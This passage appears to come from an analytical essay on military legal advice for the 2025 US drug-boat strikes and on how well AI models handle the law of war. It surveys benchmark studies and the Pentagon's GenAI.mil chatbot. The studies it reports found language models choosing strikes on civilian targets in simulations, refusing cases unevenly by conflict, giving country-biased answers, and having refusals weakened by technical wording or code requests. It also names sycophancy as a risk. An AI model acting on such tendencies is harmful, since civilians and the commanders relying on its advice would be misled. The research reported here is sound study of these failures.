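The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied this. According to The Daily Beast, he told the Journal that no Pentagon lawyers with knowledge of the strikes had raised concerns about their legality, and that the administration was on "firm legal ground". Taken at face value, this contradicts the sources of both NBC News and the Journal. But the denial covers only lawyers "with knowledge of the strikes", and officials could argue that a lawyer who objected to a plan in August did not know the details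 of the strikes that followed.

In October 2025 Charles Young, a former senior Pentagon lawyer, testified under oath to a Senate committee that the OLC's opinion came out of a working group of lawyers from several departments and the CIA, and that judge advocates had taken part. Stein, Kaufman and colleagues (2026) quote this testimony in their brief for the ACLU, *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs’ Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment*, and cite a Washington Post report that the group was unanimous.

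If Meagher was not in the group, it could have been unanimous even if Meagher objected. The Post's anonymous source described a "restricted" panel of eight. According to Just Security, the Post also reported that government lawyers who raised concerns later lost their positions. If so, the lack of dissent on the panel is weak evidence that the lawyers agreed. Hegseth's dismissal of the services' top lawyers months earlier may also have discouraged dissent.

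The OLC issued its opinion on 5 September, three days after the first strike, so the finished document could not have been the basis for overruling Meagher in August. The working group may have agreed on the conclusion earlier, as Young's account suggests, but a lawyer at Southern Command who asked for the government's full reasoning before the first strike could not have received it in its final form.

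### The armed-conflict theory

The administration argues that the United States is in a non-international armed conflict with certain drug cartels, meaning a war between a state and an organised armed group. If so, international humanitarian law applies, and the military may attack lawful targets without first trying to arrest anyone. According to government officials cited in The Intercept's *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly*, the opinion treats the drugs on the boats as military targets because their sale funds the cartels.

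Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, read the opinion and said that the violence in such a conflict must be too serious for the police to handle, and that the groups must have something like a military hierarchy, with military plans and aims. The ACLU's lawyers reply that drug trafficking is a crime, not protracted armed violence, and that the cartels are not organised armed groups in the legal sense. Without an armed conflict, the rules of war do not permit killing the crews, and the strikes are killings of criminal suspects.

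Drugs are also a doubtful target, because a military objective must contribute effectively to military action. The United States has long held that military objectives can include goods whose sale pays for an enemy's war, such as oil, but many other states and scholars reject that view. Even on the American view, the enemy must be fighting a war. A lawful attack on the cargo would not make the crew lawful targets. If they are civilians, their expected deaths count in the proportionality assessment.

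Meagher's reported objection was therefore more fundamental than most that a staff judge advocate makes. The lawyer in the apartment-block example accepts that there is a war and disputes one way of fighting it, but a lawyer who denies that there is a war rejects the basis of the whole campaign. A local commander cannot settle that dispute. According to Himes, an officer who doubts an order can raise the concern up the chain of command, but it "bumps pretty quickly into those who have issued the OLC opinion". Himes thought the opinion was probably "sufficient to tick the box for military officers".

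The objection also had little support higher up. Two former executive branch lawyers, writing for Just Security, called the strikes an apparent "historic collapse" of two safeguards, the independence of Defense Department lawyers and others' deference to their advice. They noted that Southern Command's commander was reportedly stepping down after expressing concern about the operations. In March 2026, a senator asked the commander's successor, General Francis Donovan, about releasing the opinion. Donovan replied that the department controlled its release and that he was "just carrying out the assigned tasks".

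### The second strike of 2 September 2025

The first missile on 2 September capsized the boat and left two men clinging to the hull. They drifted for about 45 minutes while an American aircraft filmed them. Admiral Frank Bradley, who then led Joint Special Operations Command, ordered a second strike that killed them both.

Bradley consulted the command's staff judge advocate before each attack, according to The Intercept's government sources. A member of Congress, speaking anonymously about a classified briefing, told The Intercept that Bradley had said the lawyer considered the second strike lawful. Bradley reportedly added that there was some debate at first, but that no one in the room dissented by the time of the strike. On the record, a spokeswoman for Special Operations Command confirmed only that Bradley had sought advice from a lawyer "and then made a decision". The lawyer has not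 spoken publicly, so the only public account of the advice comes second-hand from the commander who relied on it.

Even if the OLC's theory is correct, it cannot easily justify this strike. IHL forbids attacks on people who are out of the fight because of shipwreck, unless they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The Pentagon's own *Law of War Manual* calls such attacks "dishonorable and inhumane". An official familiar with Bradley's thinking told The Intercept that Bradley did not see the men's waving as a "two-arm surrender", but shipwrecked people do not have to surrender to be protected. The Pentagon's AI chatbot reportedly called a hypothetical strike of this kind unlawful.

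According to Lawfare, the defence of the second strike cannot be separated from the administration's theory of the campaign. If the drugs are the target, a floating wreck that may still hold some of them remains a target, and the two deaths become incidental harm. The commander would still have had to consider feasible precautions. Forty-five minutes passed without reported fire from the survivors, which suggests there was at least time to consider rescuing them first.

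Todd Huntley, a former Navy lawyer who advised special operations forces, cautioned that nobody can know what the staff judge advocate advised without hearing from that lawyer. The lawyer may have objected or written a memo. Huntley also said that a commander who stops trusting a lawyer, perhaps because the lawyer always says no, will typically have them reassigned. A source quoted by Fox News claimed that hundreds of people had watched the attack, including dozens of lawyers. Even if this is right, we know little about what those lawyers thought, because nobody has published a record of their advice.

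*From Denial to Defiance* (2025) reported that Hegseth said in December he fully supported the second strike and "would have made the same call". An unnamed official at Special Operations Command told The Intercept that Bradley was happy to take responsibility. In October the military rescued two survivors of another strike and sent them home. One official took their rescue and return as proof that the military knew the September killings were wrong, but the decision might also reflect new legal advice or a wish to avoid another scandal.

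### What outsiders learned, and when

| | Interrogation, 2003 | Boat strikes, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the objection | Signed memos | Unknown for Meagher; some other military lawyers reportedly wrote theirs down |
| When the public learned of the dispute | 2004 | Autumn 2025, within about three months |
| When the public could read the objection | July 2005, after more than two years | Not yet |
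| When the public could read the OLC opinion | April 2008, after five years | Not yet |
| Official position | Confirmed by the lawyers and the documents | Denied by the Pentagon |

The boat-strike objections became known much faster than the 2003 dispute, but they have been harder to assess. The 2003 memos show which law Rives thought the methods broke and why Romig rejected the necessity defence. Outsiders have no such text from Meagher, so they cannot tell whether the objection concerned the existence of an armed conflict, the standard for identifying targets or something narrower, and they cannot check the Pentagon's denial against a document.

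The government let members of Congress read the nearly 50-page OLC opinion but has kept it from the public. Young defended this by noting that the Obama administration had also for years withheld its legal basis for strikes. The ACLU and the Center for Constitutional Rights sued for the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act in December 2025.

On 30 September 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer ruled that the government could not withhold the legal opinion as internal deliberation or ordinary legal advice, because officials had treated it as the working law of the campaign. He accepted that a privilege for communications with the president might still protect the whole document, unless officials had shared it too widely.

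Limiting who reads the opinion strengthens the government's claim of privilege, but makes it less likely that the military lawyers advising on each strike have seen the reasoning they are supposed to apply. Engelmayer said that the Pentagon's general counsel, Matthews, had attested that only a limited group of senior officials and military leaders, or their lawyers, had seen the department's copy. Engelmayer observed that commanders could follow the opinion without reading it if someone told them its conclusions. According to ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026), the judge added that a commander's need to know the limits of his authority "does not make him a presidential adviser".

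Engelmayer ordered the government to identify everyone who had seen the opinion, and refused on 27 October to withdraw the order. The government filed another declaration on 10 November, according to the docket in the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration’s Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*, and the two sides were still arguing a week later. Meanwhile, the strikes continued, and one on 30 November killed six people (Ceder, 2026, *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*).

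Even if the plaintiffs win, they will obtain only the opinion that prevailed, because their case no longer covers any other document. Whatever Meagher wrote in August 2025 would remain secret unless the government releases it, Congress publishes it or someone leaks it.

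## How reliable lawyers and AI models are on the law of war

The memos of 2003 show that military lawyers can be right when the officials above them are wrong. They do not show how often this happens, because armed forces do not publish the advice behind the thousands of attacks that cause no scandal. Evidence on lawyers' reliability comes from experiments and interviews, while evidence on AI models comes almost entirely from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. No published study appears to have given military lawyers and AI models the same IHL cases, so nobody can yet say which gives better advice.

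### How far experts agree on proportionality

The main experiment on human judgment is *Unreliable Protection* (2020), by the philosopher Daniel Statman, the public policy scholar Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues. According to Canadian Friends of the Hebrew University, the participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who specialise in the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens. They read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much civilian harm would be legitimate in each.

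The researchers judged the answers by two standards, sensitivity and convergence. Sensitivity means a person's answers respond to the considerations that matter under the rule. Someone who would accept as many civilian deaths for destroying a truck as for destroying a headquarters would fail this standard. Convergence means people who face the same facts give similar answers. The academics and officers did well on sensitivity and, unlike the lay participants, understood the principle in the abstract, but neither group reached a reasonable degree of convergence.

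For example, two such experts could agree that a busy command post justifies more civilian harm than a nearly empty one, but one might accept up to 3 expected civilian deaths and the other up to 30 (invented figures).

A follow-up article by three of the researchers, *In Bello Proportionality* (2022), argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It proposes approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from the character of the person acting. A commander would then ask roughly what a decent and conscientious officer would do. But decent officers can also disagree about how many deaths are too many, so the proposal may not reduce the disagreement.

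The article's doubt about expert guidance is also too strong if applied to everything a legal adviser does. The experiment tested only the hardest part of the job. As Statman told the Israel Democracy Institute, some war crimes are easy to identify. Even when planners expect an attack to kill civilians, the adviser seldom has to name the highest acceptable number of deaths. The lawyer in the apartment-block example could rule out Option A without naming a number, because Option B was available. Advisers also have manuals, colleagues and a technical chain, so their answers may vary less than those of people answering a survey alone.

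The experiment makes it harder to test anyone's advice on proportionality, because there is no agreed number to compare it with. An AI model's agreement or disagreement with one lawyer doesn't show whether its answer is right, since another lawyer may give a different answer.

### What interviews with military lawyers can show

For her 2010 article "Military Lawyers on the Battlefield", the American law professor Laura Dickinson interviewed judge advocates who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan. She found that they could help make commanders comply with the law, and she linked their influence to how the armed forces organise them. Lawyers had more influence if they worked alongside commanders, believed in the rules, had their own hierarchy and could help get violators punished.

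Craig Jones, a political geographer, interviewed American and Israeli military lawyers for *The War Lawyers* (2020). He argues that their involvement in targeting can enable and legitimise violence, and sometimes extend it.

Both studies could be right about the same lawyer. An adviser who persuades the targeting cell to use a smaller bomb and then approves the strike has reduced the harm and made the attack easier to order and defend. Both studies rely heavily on what lawyers said about their own work, so they are good evidence of how lawyers gain influence but weaker evidence of how many attacks the lawyers changed. Neither measured how often the advice was correct. If lawyers have as much influence as both authors believe, their mistakes can do a lot of harm.

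### Models that choose targets

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how language models behave when they make the decisions themselves. Each run simulated an air conflict between six anonymous countries, all played by the same model. In each of 14 turns, every country chose three actions from a menu of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Drinkall ran three models 30 times each and split the runs equally between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

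Two of the metrics count strikes on civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps, and strikes on dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations. Two more measure the average and the worst expected harm from these strikes. To calculate harm, Drinkall gave each type of target a number of civilian deaths based on three historical attacks, for example 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital.

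| Model | Runs with at least one strike on a civilian target | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 (Meta) | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 (Google) | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The average number of expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The choice of model affected the number of civilian strikes, but the region made no clear difference.

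The percentages in the first column can mislead, because a single civilian strike by any of the six countries counts as a breach for the whole run. Each country takes up to three actions in each of 14 turns, so a run contains up to 252 choices. Civilian strikes were therefore about 1.4% of LLaMA-3.1's choices and about 0.4% of Gemini-2.5's. That is still alarming, since an officer who bombed a hospital or a refugee camp once in every 70 decisions would belong in prison. All three models averaged about five civilian strikes in the runs with a breach, so they differed mainly in how often they began to bomb civilians.

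Dual-use strikes are not necessarily unlawful, and Drinkall does not claim to compare the models with objectively correct decisions. The simulation also had no human players, so it cannot show whether officers would have done better. All three companies have since replaced the models tested.

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on more detailed cases. They took 136 situations from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and had nine models act as the tactical commander and draft a plan. Experts in military law wrote checklists of what a lawful plan had to respect, and a panel of three AI models used them to mark the plans.

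Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92.0% of the places where a plan could have broken it, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85.0%. Three models small enough to run on a laptop scored between 31.0% and 38.5%. Compressing one of these to save memory cut its score from 31.0% to 7.5%. A small model may be the only one that a unit can use when it has lost contact with its headquarters.

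Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations, and attacks on protected sites made up 27%. The models that broke the law most often also failed most often to mention the relevant rule, so Li and colleagues attribute most violations to a failure to recognize that a rule applied. Asking the models to reason before they answered raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points and brought Claude Opus 4.6 to 94.5%.

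These results have some weaknesses. The three models on the marking panel were also among the nine tested. The models also refused some cases, GPT-5.4 Pro as many as 18.4%. All three commercial models refused scenarios from the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused one from the former Soviet Union, although the violence was comparable. A model that would not discuss a particular war would be of little use as a legal adviser to the forces fighting it.

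Li and colleagues also removed sentences from the scenarios to imitate poor intelligence. With 60% of the sentences gone, the tactical quality of Claude Opus 4.6's plans fell from 0.84 to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models did not reliably become more cautious or ask for the missing information, and they often relied on whatever simple facts remained, such as troop numbers. This part of the test measured tactics rather than law, but the same habit would be dangerous in a legal adviser, who has to notice when intelligence is missing or out of date, as it was at Minab.

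### Models that answer legal questions

Models score higher on direct questions about the rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American texts on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. Average scores ranged from 81.1% for a small model, Mistral 7B, to 95.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Most of the models were small or already old.

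One of the sample questions shows why such scores can be so high. It describes an attack that is likely to kill 15 civilians and has a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer restates the rules on proportionality and precautions. The wrong answers are that any civilian death makes an attack illegal and that civilians have no protection from incidental harm. A model can therefore get full marks by recognising the rules, without deciding whether 15 deaths would be excessive, although a commander would expect a lawyer to give a view on that.

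The benchmark also includes questions unrelated to attacks, such as who must answer queries about a general's financial disclosure. AI models drafted the questions from the official texts, and people checked them. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model knows the written rules, but the answers must be unambiguous, which excludes most questions that need a lawyer.

A harder test covers international human rights law, a related body of law that protects people from their own governments in peacetime as well as in war. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot of HumRightsBench, with questions on the right to water in fictional places such as a slum with dry public taps. Gemini 3 scored 0.577 overall, GPT-5 scored 0.537, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.508, and Qwen 3.5-9B, a much smaller model, scored 0.339.

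A model can choose the right legal rule and still misapply it to the facts. The three larger models chose the right rule from a list 72% to 77% of the time, but they identified which kind of obligation the state had most clearly violated only 47% to 54% of the time. None scored above 24% when ranking several rules by relevance.

Some of the low scores may be due to flaws in the test. Reviewers noted that some cases could involve more than one kind of failure, so an answer marked wrong might be defensible. On the open questions about remedies, two people rated 40 of the models' answers to calibrate an automatic marking system. Their agreement on which answers were good enough was 0.02, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their detailed ratings matched somewhat better, but this is a weak basis for marking answers. The pilot did not test the law of war, and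 it is better evidence that legal reasoning is hard to measure than that models are bad at it.

Legal advice should also stay the same when only the names of the countries change. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 5,600 pairs of prompts about possible war crimes, aggression and other violations. The prompts in each pair had the same facts, but with the attacker and the victim swapped. Another model scored the difference between the answers from 0 to 15.

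All seven models were less even-handed with countries in conflict or political tension, such as Russia and Ukraine, than with fictional countries or pairs such as France and Germany. The average gap ranged from 0.50 to 2.11 points, so the effect was mostly modest. Some models refused to analyse the case, or rejected its facts, for only one of the two countries, which accounted for much of their gap. Rewording the opening sentence also changed the answers considerably, though less than swapping the countries did. The researchers tested only models that anyone can download, and turned off or limited their step-by-step reasoning, so the leading commercial models may do better.

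In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) found that most of the eleven models they tested were more willing to accept restrictions on human rights when asked in Chinese or Hindi than in English. Coalition members who consult the same model in different languages could therefore receive different advice on the same facts.

### Models that look for violations

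The closest thing to a test of error-spotting is a small experiment that Li and colleagues ran to check their marking system. Five models judged whether the plans in 27 cases were lawful. On average, they agreed with human experts 71.1% of the time when they relied on their own legal judgment and 88.9% of the time when they were given the experts' checklist.

The published percentages imply that the experts considered 13 of the plans lawful and 14 unlawful. Without the checklist, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result, but it missed 4 of the 14 unlawful plans and wrongly objected to 2 of the 13 lawful ones. The two weakest models missed 6 and wrongly objected to 3. With the checklist, Claude Opus 4.6 missed 2 and wrongly objected to none.

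The improvement is large, but much of it is due to the people who wrote the checklist. They had already worked out which legal points mattered, so the model only had to check whether the plan met them. A brigade lawyer with an unfamiliar target has no such list for that attack, though a force could prepare general ones. The models were also reviewing military plans, not legal opinions. Errors in an opinion may be harder to detect than a plan to shell a hospital, because the opinion may cite the right rule and reason sensibly but rely on an out-of-date map.

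### Three different skills

In a war game, a model has to pursue its country's aims, respond to its enemies and obey the law at the same time. It may be able to state that hospitals are protected and still bomb one, because it is playing an aggressive state or putting winning first. It may also avoid a hospital because bombing it brings no benefit in the game, without taking the law into account. Its choice of target therefore shows how it behaves in that setting, but not whether it could explain the rule to a commander.

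To answer a legal question, a model must find the rule and apply it to the facts. The wording of the question usually helps it find the rule. "Is Option A proportionate?" points to the proportionality rule, but may distract the model from the more important point that Option A is unlawful anyway because Option B is available.

Someone who reviews advice gets less help, because nobody has pointed out whether there is a mistake or where it is. The reviewer has to check the law, the facts and the reasoning, and notice what is missing, such as an option the first lawyer never considered. Fluent writing can hide an error. A reviewer who finds a mistake must be willing to contradict a colleague, and sycophancy could make this harder for an AI model.

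*From Rogue to Safe AI* (2025) tested whether eight models would refuse prompts that openly broke IHL. A standard safety instruction improved most models' explanations for refusing, but technical wording and requests for computer code still exposed weaknesses. Refusing such requests is important, but a model that refuses to help bomb a hospital may still be unable to advise on whether a power station that supplies both a hospital and a barracks can lawfully be attacked.

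### How to compare lawyers and models fairly

Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026), in *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, describe how faculty panels gave four commercial AI models the same oral examination that senior officers take at the end of their course. All four passed, and according to an earlier version of the article, no examiner failed any of them. The examination covers strategy, not law, but its unscripted questions revealed differences between the models that general benchmarks had missed.

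A legal version would give current models and practising legal advisers from several states the same case files, manuals and time. One round could allow 18 minutes per case and another 108 seconds, as in the earlier example of an overloaded headquarters. Each file would specify which state's reading of the law applies, since a British and an American lawyer may correctly give different answers about the man on the ridge. The cases would have to be new, because models may have learned published ones in training. Li and colleagues discarded any scenario that a model seemed to remember.

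In the first part, participants would write a short opinion on a proposed attack. They would have to decide whether the attack is lawful, explain why, list any missing facts, and separate legal limits from policy.

In the second part, participants would review opinions written by other lawyers. Half would be sound and half would contain one serious mistake. A flawed opinion might treat the local commander's limit of 5 expected deaths as a rule of IHL, overlook the night strike, or rely on a four-year-old image. Participants would have to identify the mistake and explain why it matters, since anyone who guessed "sound" or "flawed" would be right half the time. The results should show separately how many mistakes each participant caught and how many sound opinions they wrongly rejected.

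A test of legal review must contain mistakes that are hard enough to find. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026) reports perfect scores for an AI system that checked statements by fictional states. The researchers warn against giving these scores much weight, because most of the bad statements openly declared that international law or basic rights did not apply. The test contained no borderline cases, where people most need help.

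Before the test, a separate panel of perhaps 15 experts from several states would answer every question independently. Their answers would determine how to mark each question.

| The panel's answers | Example | Marking |
|---|---|---|
| At least 13 of the 15 agree | May the commander choose Option A if Option B is feasible and offers a similar advantage? | Right or wrong |
| The experts disagree | Are 2 expected deaths excessive if most of the brigade's staff have probably left? | No marks for choosing a side, but marks for explaining the dispute and which facts would change the answer |
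| The experts give a range of numbers | How many expected deaths could destroying this command post justify? | Wrong if far outside the range, or if the number falls as the military advantage rises |
| The experts say a vital fact is missing | Is this building a lawful target if the newest image is four years old? | Right only if the participant asks for a newer image |

This system would not penalize a lawyer or a model for taking a minority view that a competent expert could hold. It also would not accept every answer just because the experts disagree. If the panel's answers range from 0 to 30 deaths, for example, an answer of 200 would still be wrong.

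Participants could also estimate how many of the experts would consider the attack lawful. The marker can square the difference between the estimate and the true share, so that large errors count more. If 9 of the 15 experts consider it lawful, or 60%, an estimate of 95% scores 0.35², or about 0.12, while an estimate of 55% scores 0.05², or 0.0025. A low average would show that a participant knows where the law is unsettled, which a commander needs to hear. This score should remain separate from any score for legal reasoning, because a participant could predict what lawyers think without reasoning well about the law.

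The choice of experts would affect the results. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, an earlier experiment with 331 lawyers and legal academics, examined what shapes people's judgments of proportionality in targeted killings. If the panel's members share a political outlook or all come from one armed force, their preferences could shape the answer key. The organisers should also include questions on which experts are known to disagree. The ICRC's expert meeting on proportionality, for instance, included a session on how the protection of a force's own troops bears on the assessment.

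Some cases should appear in several versions, with the countries swapped, the text translated or the wording less tidy. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) distorted 100 law exam questions to resemble the way people without a lawyer describe their problems. A tired staff officer's message may be just as untidy. Models can answer every version afresh, but a lawyer would remember the first, so different lawyers would have to answer different versions. A model that gives the same answer 20 times is closer to one lawyer answering 20 times than to 20 experts who agree.

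The markers should not know whether a person or a model wrote an opinion, and a length limit and a common format would help to hide this. At least two people should mark each written answer and publish how often they agreed, because the two raters in the HumRightsBench pilot agreed so poorly. Thais and colleagues object to using their own benchmark on human lawyers, and say that assessing lawyers would require quite different methods. Organisers would therefore have to try out the questions on practising advisers before using them in a test.

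The test would also need many more than 27 cases. If a participant's true accuracy is 80%, the margin of error with 27 cases is about 15 percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish most of the models that Li and colleagues compared. With 200 cases, the margin would be about 6 points.

Armed forces are in the best position to run such a test, because they employ the lawyers and can use realistic intelligence. AI companies have given the subject little attention. Shoker and Dorsey report that the companies do not test models on international law or military decision support when deciding whether they are safe enough to sell. They also argue that testing a model alone is not enough, because its effect depends on the data, the people using it, the command structure and the pace of operations. After comparing lawyers and models separately, the organisers would have to test them together.

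## AI as a further legal adviser

An AI system acts as a further adviser if it produces its own assessment of what IHL requires, whether or not a human lawyer is also advising. Armed forces already have language models that can do this, though they introduced most of them for office work. It matters who reads the output, because a lawyer is better placed than a commander to recognise a bad legal argument.

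### Three arrangements

| Arrangement | Who reads the output | Typical use | What the reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant to the lawyer | The legal adviser | Summarise a target folder and draft an opinion | The law and, with the targeting cell's help, the facts |
| Chatbot for the commander | The commander or an operator | Ask whether a strike tonight would be lawful | The facts, but seldom the law |
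| Legal prompts in targeting software | Analysts and planners in the targeting cell | Receive a warning while filling in the target folder | Whether the warning fits the target |

In the apartment-block example, an assistant would draft an opinion on the night strike and the lawyer would correct it before the commander saw anything. A commander with a chatbot would read the uncorrected draft. Prompts would appear earlier, when the analyst first enters the block as a target. The software might request the date of the newest image or warn that there is a kindergarten on the ground floor. The analyst would get the warning without having to think of a legal question, but may start clicking past it if it appears on every target.

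### What armed forces have bought and built

The closest known project to a purpose-built legal adviser for attacks is an assistant for judge advocates. VISIMO, a Pittsburgh company, announced in January 2022 that it and the military academy at West Point had won a US Air Force contract to develop it (VISIMO, 2022). The tool would analyse the text and images in a target package to speed up the legal review. VISIMO's chief data scientist called the existing, largely manual review a "bottleneck" that put American forces in danger. Legal scholars from West Point's Lieber Institute were advising on the design.

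The contract covered only the first phase of a small-business programme, and VISIMO was still looking for Pentagon partners for the second. Neither the company nor the Air Force appears to have announced a second contract or a working tool. The project therefore shows that the Air Force was interested in such an assistant, but it does not show that one works.

GenAI.mil is far more widely available and much less specialised. The War Department (2025) launched this chatbot platform on 9 December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini. Hegseth told staff by email that it was on the desktops of all military personnel, civilians and contractors (Lopez, 2025, *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*). The Pentagon later added versions of ChatGPT and Grok (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). It cleared the government version of Gemini for controlled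 unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. At launch the platform could not take classified data (404 Media, *Pete Hegseth Says the Pentagon's New Chatbot Will Make America 'More Lethal'*), so a judge advocate could use it to look up a rule but not to analyse a classified target folder.

The Dutch defence ministry has its own chatbot, DefGPT. *Digital yes-men*, from the Asser Institute, a research centre for international law in The Hague, describes it as a version of ChatGPT that will help the army's operators in wartime. The government's Algorithm Register entry, *DefGPT*, describes a more modest tool that defence staff have had since November 2024 for everyday tasks such as summarising documents and drafting text or code. It runs an openly available OpenAI model offline on the ministry's own computers. The ministry has not trained the model on its own data, but links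 to internal sources provide military context. A person has to assess the output.

Neither chatbot is a legal tool, but users can ask either one a legal question. Researchers at the University of Amsterdam are studying this kind of use in a project called LegAId. They expect commanders or operators to ask chatbots for their state's legal position, an assessment of a planned operation, or a report with legal conclusions on a completed one. The team includes lawyers, social scientists and staff of TNO, a Dutch research organisation. Its seed grant covers research on such assistants but not building one for the armed forces.

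Some military lawyers want AI mainly for work unrelated to attacks. In June 2026 the U.S. Air Force asked companies to propose AI tools to help a legal office in Washington handle legal data and military justice faster, according to Govly's *USAF Solicitation for AI/ML Solutions to Optimize Legal Data and Military Justice* (2026).

Prompts built into targeting software are still rudimentary. Targeting Workbench, a Palantir application that the US Air Force uses, has optional AI that scans data sources for signs that civilians or civilian infrastructure are at risk, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. This gives planners facts relevant to the legal assessment but no guidance on what the law requires. Cadets at West Point have written software that gives tactical decisions an ethical score, and are testing it in a philosophy class.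 A single score would be a poor form of legal advice, because a plan could do well on most points and still be unlawful on one.

### The chatbot and the shipwrecked men

Minutes after GenAI.mil launched, someone asked it about a case that closely resembled the boat strike of 2 September 2025. Wilkins describes the user's Reddit screenshot of the exchange in *Hegseth’s New Pentagon AI Is Telling Military Personnel His Boat Strike Was Completely Illegal*. Posing as a commander, the user described ordering a missile strike on a suspected drug boat and then a second "to blow up the survivors" clinging to the wreckage. The chatbot replied that several of these actions would clearly violate Pentagon policy and the law of armed conflict. It called the order to kill the survivors "unambiguously illegal" and said a service member would have to disobey it.

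An anonymous screenshot is weak evidence, but Straight Arrow News found a military source with access to the chatbot who had received a similar answer, so the tool probably produced such answers.

The question was also easy. Above the Law's *Pentagon Unveils New GenAI Platform* points out that the rules of war are meant to be simple enough for the lowest-ranked combatant to follow. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* gives an order to fire on shipwrecked people as its example of a clearly illegal order. A model that had learned this passage would need little legal reasoning to answer correctly.

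The user also made the question easier by stating that the second missile was meant to kill the survivors. Defenders of the real strike argued that the target was the wreck and any drugs still on it. A harder prompt would have described a floating wreck with two men on it that might also contain cargo, and asked whether the commander could destroy it. The chatbot would then have had to consider whether there was an armed conflict, whether drugs can be a military objective, and whether the commander could have rescued the men first.

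The episode shows that a tool the Pentagon had just given its whole workforce could contradict its leaders' position. One answer cannot show how often the tool is right, or whether it would have given the same answer to a commander who described the strike as lawful and asked for confirmation. The answer also had no effect on any operation. A staff judge advocate who calls an order unlawful can take the matter to a senior lawyer, but an answer to an anonymous user goes no further unless someone passes it on.

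### Could an AI system satisfy Article 82?

If an AI system could count as a legal adviser under Article 82 of Additional Protocol I, a state could use software to meet its duty to make advisers available. No state appears to have claimed this, and neither the ICRC's guidance nor Dinstein's article for the Lieber Institute discusses it, so the argument has to start from the text of Article 82.

The best argument for AI as a legal adviser is that Article 82 describes a job and leaves open who or what does it. The negotiators dropped both "employ" and "qualified" from the draft. The ICRC's 2003 guidance gives the aim as access to "sound advice" and leaves each state to decide the advisers' role and working conditions. It also requires an adequate level of expertise, but a good enough model might meet that test. Dinstein accepts that a headquarters can send legal advice electronically, so the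 adviser need not be in the room. A small state with three military lawyers could argue that a reliable model serves the purpose of Article 82 better than a lawyer whom commanders cannot reach.

One argument against counting AI as a legal adviser is that "legal advisers" ordinarily means people, and the rest of the treaty supports this reading. The ICRC reads Article 82 together with Article 6, on training "qualified personnel", and its 2021 guidance describes advisers as recruits from civilian or military life. The rule's history also supports it. States began to employ lawyers when manuals were no longer enough, and a chatbot that explains the manual on request could be seen as just a more convenient manual.

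Software can warn commanders without being asked, but it lacks the rank that Dinstein expects legal advisers to have. His good-faith defence for commanders who follow mistaken advice also rests partly on the adviser being "an expert formally deployed" as the law requires. If an AI system counted as that expert, the commander would have the same defence, but there would be no lawyer to charge as an accomplice.

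Article 82 does not mention rank or criminal liability, so these points show only what would follow from accepting an AI as a legal adviser. Even without them, the argument against accepting one is stronger, because it gives the words their usual meaning and fits the rest of the treaty. The argument in favour depends mainly on what the negotiators left out. They probably did not define "legal adviser" because nobody in 1977 doubted that a legal adviser was a person.

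This reading still lets states use AI. A lawyer at a division headquarters who uses an AI assistant to answer four brigades more quickly is still the legal adviser available to each of them. A state would be in a weaker position if it withdrew its brigades' lawyers because the commanders had a chatbot. It would have to show that those commanders could still reach a human lawyer when necessary.

### The case for an AI adviser

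The American interest in AI legal advice comes partly from a fear that commanders will not have time to consult a lawyer. General Mike Murray, then head of the US Army command that prepares for future wars, recalled in 2021 that a lawyer had always been at the map board when he commanded troops in Afghanistan. He warned that in a faster war "you're not going to have 30 seconds" to consult one. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War* reports that Murray offered no solution and that the speakers after him did not seem to have one either.

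In 2019, Coppersmith argued in *Autonomous Weapons Need Autonomous Lawyers* that human legal advisers would struggle to keep up with weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Coppersmith, an Air Force lawyer and reserve colonel who also ran a software company, wanted the Air Force to build an AI specialised in operational law. It would support autonomous weapons, the staff who use them and their human lawyers.

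The system would learn from records of past operations. Coppersmith's example was the more than 20,000 combat air sorties flown each year over Iraq and Syria between 2015 and 2017, with their outcomes and the rules of engagement then in force. The system could advise any number of users at once, and a single update would apply new rules of engagement across the whole theatre. It would refer questions to a human when authorities conflicted or were missing, and lawyers would test and refine it. Coppersmith accepted that judge advocates still gave better advice in 2019 but expected AI to catch up. He also suggested that failing to build legal rules into autonomous weapons might one day violate the law of war.

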